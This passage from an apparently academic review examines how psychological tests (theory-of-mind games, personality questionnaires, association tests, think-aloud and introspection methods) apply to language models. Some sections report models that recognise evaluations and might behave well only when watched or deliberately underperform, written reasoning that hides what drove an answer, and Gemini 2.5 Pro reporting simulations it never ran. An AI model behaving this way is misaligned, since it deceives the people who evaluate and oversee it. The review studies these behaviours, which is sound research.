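Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced stories with games in which a player gains by anticipating an opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's expectations, so the player had to think about what the program would expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which did not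 differ significantly from the average of 67 people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points, but 27.8 when instructed to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

Some of the gain from the instruction may have come from making the models less repetitive. The instruction may also have brought out a hidden ability to predict the opponent in GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But it raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4 too, even though that model's predictions were right less often than chance. Across the groups of people and models, those that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

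The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors that used arbitrary letters, so that the models could not rely on patterns of play learned from text about the real game. The models faced three increasingly sophisticated opponents, and GPT-5 adjusted to each and did better than people. However, people had three seconds for each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and received a written history, which gave GPT-5 an advantage unrelated to understanding opponents. Sohail and colleagues collected their model data between August and October 2025, so newer models may do better.

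### Passing for the wrong reasons

A model may pass a test because its training data contained the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. It may also pass because the right answers correlate with a superficial feature of the wording.

Researchers can guard against the simplest kind of contamination by writing new questions. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original versions of Kosinski's stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September of that year. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items to match each published test they used, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, so it had not simply memorised the published wording.

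A model tested on newly written stories could still have benefited from familiar plots. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view on which language models interpolate, handling new cases well when they are close to examples in the training data and unreliably otherwise. On this view, a model that has read many stories about a hidden marble can cope with a hidden cat, because only the nouns have changed. Ullman's alterations change the plot but keep the nouns, so they test this view better than new stories with the old structure do.

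Controlling the training data is a more direct solution. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks only on text where each verb stands next to its subject. The networks still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, so they could not have copied this from examples. An experimenter can control the training data of a small network, but not of a leading commercial model whose developer has already trained it on much of the internet.

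A model can pass some tests by always giving the same kind of answer. Strachan and colleagues used a test about faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer in every such story is no. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, got a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions, better than people. The researchers then wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and neutral versions that implied neither. People and GPT-4 responded differently to the two. LLaMA2-70B did not, so its high scores probably came from a bias towards answering that people don't know things.

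Animal researchers have faced this problem for over a century. Many follow Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers test whether explanations such as learned associations account for language models' behaviour, as they would with animals. They also acknowledge that the canon may lack justification and that researchers should not overlook what associations can achieve. They favour building a case gradually from several kinds of evidence.

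### Failing for the wrong reasons

GPT-4 did worse than people on the faux pas test, although it usually recognised that the listener would feel hurt. It lost marks by answering that the story did not give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew what made the remark hurtful. Strachan and colleagues examined 349 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and only two stated that the speaker did know. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. They suggest that its developers had trained it to be cautious about unsupported claims. Under the original scoring rules GPT-4 lacked an ability, though its first answer was arguably more accurate.

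Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows the lack of an ability, regardless of what else the task required. Researchers who test grammar, for example, may ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they may compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Asking the question adds a demand, because the model must also judge the sentences explicitly. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that such questions are no substitute for measuring probabilities. Hu and Michael Frank reported in 2024 that measured probabilities often reveal more grammatical sensitivity than explicit judgements do, and that the extra demand particularly affects smaller models.

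Comparisons can also go wrong because people get more help than the models. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on.

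A model's answers also depend on how much computation it can do before answering. A transformer that has to answer at once does a fixed amount of processing for each token it produces, and provably cannot solve some problems that require many sequential steps. It may solve them if it can write out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal processing a variable number of times without writing anything. It had to work out what was too big when someone trying to put glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

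A determined defender of the models could excuse any failure with explanations like these. Researchers have disagreed, for instance, about puzzles in which ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Language models did well on these, then did worse when the experimenters rearranged the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new version required counting positions in the rearranged alphabet, which language models do badly without the help of a computer program. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

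Millière and Rathkopf propose that a task demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. This criterion makes the question empirical, but applying it requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which behaviour alone can't supply. It also requires deciding what counts as part of the ability. In the case of GPT-4 and the transparent container, even a complete description of the mechanism would not settle whether knowing that people recognise what they look at is part of theory of mind or only a precondition for using it.

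They also object to what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which matches human performance by a different method must lack the real ability. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the model's procedure is. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at it even if no human adds that way, while one that had memorised a large table of sums would not.

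Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin by looking for human abilities, but not that an ability must match the human version to count. One could object that human abilities are the only standard available, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf's view seems right for addition, where anyone can check the answers. It is harder to apply to theory of mind, because psychologists disagree about what the ability consists of and whether false-belief tests measure it well even in people.

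Human errors also complicate comparisons between people and language models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, gave both groups questions about everyday situations. The models sometimes gave correct answers for the wrong reasons, and some of their worst mistakes resembled human ones. An experimenter who assumes that people would answer perfectly, without testing any, may fail a model for an error that most people make.

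### Participants who have read the test

Psychologists generally want participants who don't know what an experiment is about. They exclude students who have read about the test and sometimes mislead the rest about its purpose. Sohail and colleagues told their human players that they were playing against another person when the opponent was a program.

Strachan and colleagues treated every new chat with a model as "a blank slate with a new naive participant", because the model keeps no memory of earlier chats. But its training data may have included a standard false-belief story, along with the correct answer and an explanation of why psychologists ask the question.

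A test for language models may stop being useful soon after it is published. Ullman declined to release a systematic set of altered stories because developers could train a model on them until it passed without learning anything general about beliefs. In a footnote, Ullman apologised for having probably already made things harder for future researchers. Psychologists can reuse the same false-belief story with each new generation of four-year-olds because the children have not seen it before.

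A model may also recognise that it is in a test even if it has not seen that particular test before. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Test questions tend to be tidy, self-contained and slightly artificial, and the training data contains many examples of them. In 2026, developers and government evaluators found that some leading models often mention that they may be in a test in the intermediate text they write before answering, and do so nearly every time in some kinds of evaluation.

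The effect of a model recognising a test depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. If the model does its best whenever it recognises a test, measurements of its abilities are barely affected. The problem is more serious when the experimenter wants to know how the model tends to behave, such as whether it breaks a rule when nobody seems to be checking, because good behaviour during a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which would make its score too low.

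If a model writes in its intermediate text that it may be in a test, this does not prove that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Researchers have to present the same choice with and without signs of a test and compare the results. A model that writes no such suspicion may still have recognised the test, because the intermediate text is an incomplete record of the processing that produced the answer.

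## Questionnaires, indirect measures and self-reports

Unlike an ability test, a personality questionnaire has no answer key that shows whether "I worry about things" is true of the person who ticked it. Psychologists judge whether the questionnaire works by looking at how answers correlate across many people. When the subject is a language model, it isn't obvious what should replace those people.

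Researchers have given models such questionnaires anyway. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that models acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the many people who wrote their training text. If they do, a quick questionnaire might predict how a model will behave.

### How a questionnaire measures a trait

Extraversion is a latent variable, which means that nobody can observe it directly and psychologists infer it from its supposed effects. On the standard account, a person's answer to a questionnaire item depends on her trait and on everything else that might affect the answer, such as her mood:

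answer = loading × trait + error

An item's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose we measure traits and answers in standard deviations above or below the average, and "I start conversations" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion and "I enjoy parties" has a loading of 0.7. Someone whose extraversion is 1.5, with an error of −0.3 on the first item, gives that item an answer of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9.

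Psychologists see only the answers, so they have to infer the latent variables from them. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two items across the population is the product of their loadings, here 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An item unrelated to extraversion would correlate with neither. Factor analysis uses the correlations among all the items to estimate how many latent variables there are and which items depend on each. In people, it often yields the traits known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings).

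A questionnaire that gets consistent answers is reliable, but it may not measure what its name suggests. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a clinical thermometer that shows the same maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water. Lin also cites a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score.

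The method fails with only one respondent. If the person in the example fills in the questionnaire a hundred times, her extraversion stays at 1.5, so any correlation between her answers must come from the errors.

### One respondent or a thousand

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated each model as a population to sample from. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and ran the same questionnaires about 400 times on each of three GPT models, varying how randomly the model picked its tokens. One questionnaire covered six broad traits, and the other covered dark traits, with items like "I enjoy seeing people hurt".

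People's answers to the broad questionnaire grouped roughly as theory predicts. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped mostly arbitrarily, and in both models one factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing lowers the trait score.

GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty, which on its own would have suggested that the model was dangerous. But its cruelty scores rose with its scores for honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33.

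Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like one individual than a population, in which case factor analysis could not find its traits. They argue that even then, the correlations between traits should have matched those in people. This argument seems weak, because a fixed trait can't produce any correlation. However, something other than honesty evidently made GPT-3.5's answers rise and fall together.

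In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues simulated a population of respondents by giving each model different characters to play. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 simulated respondents. They tested 18 models on two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

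If both questionnaires measure the same traits, a character who scores high on extraversion in one should also score high on it in the other. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest Flan-PaLM, a Google model. For models with no post-training, it was close to zero. In the larger post-trained models, trait scores were also related to scores on the other tests much as they are in people.

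These results seem to contradict those of Peereboom and colleagues, but the differences between respondents had different sources in the two studies. Serapio-García and colleagues created differences by assigning characters, and the models inferred what else would be true of each character. This shows that a model has learned which answers go together, but not what it is like without an assigned character, just as we would learn little about an actor's own personality from how consistently he answered in character. The researchers call the traits "synthetic" and found that they could raise or lower the traits by instructing a model, for example, to be extremely talkative.

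### Response bias

A third approach is to treat each model as one respondent and compare models with each other. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 post-trained models. They wanted to separate traits from response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item. Reverse-keyed items make this possible. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Given a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the estimates are:

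trait = midpoint + (forward − reverse) / 2

bias = (forward + reverse) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a person averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed items of a five-point neuroticism scale, whose midpoint is 3. Her trait score is 4.2 and her bias is zero. A model that averages 4.2 and 3.8 has a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. Without the reverse-keyed items, both would score 4.2 for neuroticism.

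Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the forward items for neuroticism tended to agree less with the reverse items, a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. Across the Big Five, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The models' estimated trait scores clustered near the midpoint for every trait.

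Meyer and colleagues then examined 29 scales and tasks. The fewer reverse-keyed items an instrument had, the more consistent the models' answers looked (r = −0.95), and the consistency disappeared when there were equal numbers of forward and reverse items. Tasks that measure choices had the same problem. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will appear to seek risk.

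The ten commercial models in the study had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than the average person. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that a model's answers form a recognisable pattern across repeated questionnaires, although the pattern is harder to recognise in another language. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also found fairly stable profiles. Neither result rules out response bias, because the biases Meyer and colleagues measured were also stable.

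### Self-reports and behaviour

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and tasks that psychologists have linked to personality in people. One task measured risk-taking by how many cards a model turned over when most cards earned points but some lost them. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. The researchers asked the model to answer a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's opposing view, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

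Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of these were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links were in the expected direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but didn't reliably make them more sycophantic.

Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 across tasks on risk, sycophancy and honesty, similar to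 the correlation for such answers in people. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

However, a model that can see its earlier answers may just stay consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the task in a new conversation, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy but remained for honesty. A model starts each conversation afresh, so it doesn't carry intentions from the questionnaire to the task as a person does.

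Models may have stable traits that differ from the ones psychologists identified in people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five highly reliable factors. Contreras then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three other language models rated all of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

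| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, stays cautious) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and models largely agreed about which models were guarded, so there was a real difference between models, but their self-reports did not match it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlations between self-reports and human ratings averaged only 0.09, though the individual correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 models. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants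 without making the description match their behaviour.

### An association test without reaction times

People may hide their attitudes or be unaware of them, so the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998, avoids asking about them. The participant sorts words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with words about careers, and women's names share a key with words about family. In another, the pairings are swapped. If she is faster in the first round, psychologists infer that she associates careers more strongly with men than with women.

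A transformer's single-word answer has no informative reaction time, because the amount of processing per token is fixed. In 2024, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues replaced speed with choice. They gave a model a list of words such as "salary" and "wedding" and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score for this pair of names is:

score = (share of Ben's words about careers) + (share of Julia's words about home) − 1

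If Ben gets six career words and one home word, and Julia gets the reverse, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. A model whose word assignments are unrelated to the stereotype scores about zero.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed widespread stereotyped associations, even though they appeared unbiased on more direct standard tests. Their association scores also helped predict their decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on business management and which should lead one on wedding planning.

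The adapted test probably does not measure the same thing as the original. The original measures response speed, which people find hard to control. A person who wrote "Ben" next to "salary" could easily have chosen differently. She might not even believe the stereotype, because the list gives her no other basis for choosing and she may guess that the experimenter wants her to use it. The adapted test shows that a model falls back on a stereotype when nothing else determines the answer. This helps to predict decisions, but it isn't evidence of an automatic association that conflicts with the model's considered view. Psychologists also dispute what the original measures, partly because its scores predict people's behaviour only weakly.

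Kocielnik and colleagues included a version of the test in their experiment. When a model reported a stronger intention to sort the words without bias, it tended to sort them in a more stereotyped way (r = −0.59). The researchers compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. But the experiment didn't measure effort, so the comparison assumes a mental process that the model may not have.

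Indirect tests may work better when they measure something similar to the behavior they are meant to predict. Lin describes one that measures a model's positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with how positive or negative the model's writing was.

### Thinking aloud

Psychologists also ask people to describe their thoughts. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when such reports can be trusted. If someone solving a problem says aloud what is already in her short-term memory, the report is usually accurate, and giving it has little effect on her thinking except to slow it down. But if the experimenter asks her to explain why she did something, she may have to work out an answer, which may be wrong.

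In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of this kind confabulation.

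The intermediate text that reasoning models write looks like thinking aloud. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method similar to the stockings experiment. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other arguments for A.

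Reasoning models do better, but their self-reports are still unreliable. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Written reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but it may still contribute to the answer. A model can use written steps as working memory. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's steps short or inserted a mistake to test whether the model was using them. On some tasks the final answer often changed, while on others it hardly ever did. Written reasoning is therefore probably most informative on problems that a model can't solve without it. On easier problems, the model may have settled on the answer before it writes any steps.

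### Checking reports against internal states

Nisbett and Wilson could only infer what had caused a shopper's choice. With a network, researchers can sometimes compare a report with the process inside. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components computed the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. An onlooker would have given the same explanation, which is very common in the training text.

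Even a correct report may not come from introspection, because a model might have learned the answer from text about similar models or inferred it from its own earlier output. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and trained GPT-4o on records of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o.

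The result suggests that Llama had information about itself that GPT-4o did not get from the behavioural records. But Llama may have begun to compute its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then reported a feature of the result. This would be a modest kind of privileged access, since it requires no knowledge of how the answer is produced. Models also failed to predict their own behaviour on more complex tasks.

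Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly in 2025 by inserting the state the model was supposed to report. He recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective settings. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text.

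Lindsey also made a model appear to have written an out-of-place word, such as "bread". When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word and to make up a reason for it. The model's judgement about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity.

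Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open models and found that a model can often detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify the concept. Its wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to detect injections appears in post-training and improves greatly when researchers suppress the model's tendency to refuse requests. A standard test may therefore underestimate this ability. Ordinary states may be harder to report than injected ones, because nothing about them is unusual.

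### Evidence for different claims

Suppose a model answers a questionnaire with "I am anxious". Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have either. Researchers might nevertheless use the answer to support several claims. The table's requirements for claims about labelling, traits, comparisons and simulation draw on Lin's workflow for psychological research on language models.

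| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can recognise anxious writing | Agreement with human coders on new texts |
| It tends to describe itself as anxious | The same result with reworded and reverse-keyed items |
| It has a trait that works like anxiety | Also, answers that group as the theory predicts, and scores that predict behaviour in other conversations |
| It is more anxious than people | Also, evidence that the same level of the trait produces the same answers in people and models |
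| Its answers can stand in for those of anxious people | A match with the range of answers, or the experimental effects, in a specified human population |
| Its anxiety works as it does in people | Interventions on its internal activity that show a similar process |
| Its written reasoning explains the answer | Changes to the stated reasons that change the answer, and tests for influences it left out |
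| It answered by introspection | A report that changes with the internal state and does not rely on evidence an outsider could use |

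## Explaining behaviour by the task a system was shaped to perform

Rational analysis starts from the problem that shaped a system, whereas ability tests and questionnaires start from a property that psychologists already look for in people. The researcher works out how a good solution to the problem would behave, and uses this to explain the system's behaviour at Marr's computational level. Roger Shepard took this approach in 1987 to explain how animals generalise from one stimulus to similar ones, and John Anderson named it in 1990.

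Anderson described a problem in terms of the system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. The researcher works out the ideal solution and tests whether it predicts the system's behaviour. In 1991, for example, Anderson and Lael Schooler treated memory as a system that keeps information available according to how likely a person is to need it. They found that the longer ago a word last appeared in a New York Times headline, the less likely it was to appear the next day. This likelihood fell in much the same way as people's recall does. On this account, forgetting suits a world in which people rarely need old information.

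If behaviour differs from the prediction, the researcher may have misjudged the goal or the environment. The system may also be taking a shortcut because the ideal solution needs too much computation, in which case its errors are evidence of the procedure it uses.

Identifying a person's goal, the first step, takes a lot of guesswork, but a network's developers wrote its goal down. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) matches Anderson's three factors to a network's training task, training data and design. For a pretrained language model, the problem is to predict the next token of internet text using a transformer.

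### When a strong prior overrides the evidence

Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues expected it to affect models' behaviour even in tasks that seem unrelated, such as decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13, which uses a shift of 13, is popular online for hiding the answers to puzzles. A coded message has only one correct decoding, regardless of how common the decoded sentence is.

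Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output) is the prior, the probability of a piece of text before considering the input. P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this coded message if that text were the correct decoding. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no effect. A network's estimates are rarely perfect, so the prior can determine which answer it gives.

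Suppose a message contains "punagrq", which is rot-13 for "chanted". The code for "changed" is "punatrq", only one letter different. Suppose also that the rest of the sentence makes "changed" 50 times as probable as "chanted", and that the network decodes letters well but imperfectly. With invented numbers, and only these two candidates:

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Final probability |
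|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted (correct) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 26% |
| changed | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 74% |

The prior favours the wrong word by 50 to 1, which outweighs the 18 to 1 evidence for the right one. If the message had contained "punatrq" instead, the same imperfect decoding would not have caused an error, because the evidence and the prior would have favoured the same word. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

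The training objective alone doesn't predict the error, since an ideal predictor would decode the word correctly. The prediction also depends on Anderson's third factor, the limits on what the network has learned and can compute.

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

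The frequency of the task mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three shifts most common on the internet, but under 3% for each of the other 22, whereas a person who can shift letters back by 13 places can also shift them back by 12. Several models could apply the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32, but did badly with (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use. GPT-4 decoded one message with an unusual shift as "To be or not to be". The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of error too, because a model that can't use the evidence can rely only on its prior.

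These results support the method, since few people would have thought to compare 29 with 30 without considering how the model was trained. They are weaker evidence about next-token prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text probabilities would probably favour probable text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. They also tested no human participants. People read probable sentences more easily too, though McCoy and colleagues suspect that the effects are smaller in people.

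### Reasoning models

The GPT-4 figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better on the rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

On most tasks o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one, possibly because both were too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but wrote far more intermediate text when using the second letters. Researchers can therefore use the length of this text in some of the ways they use reaction times,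 to show that one task is harder than another even when the scores are equal.

Researchers have found similar effects in newer models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes tests with pictures that contradict general knowledge. When asked to count things in these pictures, models often gave the correct number a probability near zero, but they did much better after seeing 16 examples. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to false statements, which a model may produce when the prompt supports one answer but another was more common in training.

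In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. This gap is harder to interpret because people also find counterintuitive problems hard. Reasoning generally helped. Letting a model write and run a program also helps, because a program can shift letters by 12 places as easily as by 13.

### Testing whether probabilities are coherent

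Researchers can also compare a system with a set of rules, as Marr compared a cash register with the rules of addition. One rule of probability is:

P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0

Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5 breaks this rule by 0.1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains the error in terms of bets. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The test is convenient because the experimenter doesn't need to know whether it will rain.

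Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of possible events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' errors followed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero, while those with more plus terms came out too high. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. In this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior that pulls the estimate towards 0.5. If θ is her underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, her average judgement is:

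(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become judgements of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.10. Every judgement contains the same added amount, β/(N + 2β), which cancels out only if an expression adds as many judgements as it subtracts.

On this theory, the errors are a side effect of a sensible way to estimate probabilities from a few samples. But Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the samples, fits the models' answers too. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence that people and models share a process. Newer models may not resemble people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked 25 to 30 people to judge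 each of 210 uncertain inferences, and found that eight reasoning models did not reproduce the spread of human answers.

Coherence also depends on whether researchers ask related questions in the same chat. When Filbry and colleagues used separate chats, models usually broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When they used a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that persists across conversations. A model that sees its earlier answers may simply be choosing later numbers to fit them.

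Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found more consistency across separate prompts. They asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each case, such as how likely a patient is to have kidney disease and whether to test for it. From some of the answers they inferred a single degree of belief, which they used to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the prediction put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable, and often decided differently when offered the same choice as a bet. These findings are compatible with those of Filbry and colleagues, because a model can rank patients consistently while giving probabilities that don't quite add up.

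Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise probabilities correctly. They invented classes of protein and laboratory tests, gave the models all the relevant probabilities, and compared the models' conclusions with the exact Bayesian answer after each test result. Models that had to answer at once did badly. With reasoning switched on, the larger Gemma 4 model identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run programs, it carried out the simulations and came close to the ideal.

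A reasoning model can match the ideal Bayesian answer by writing out Bayes' rule and calculating. This doesn't show that its next-token predictions follow Bayes' rule when it answers immediately, and in these experiments they did not.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Rational analysis has been most exact with small networks whose training researchers fully control. Much of this research studies in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights.

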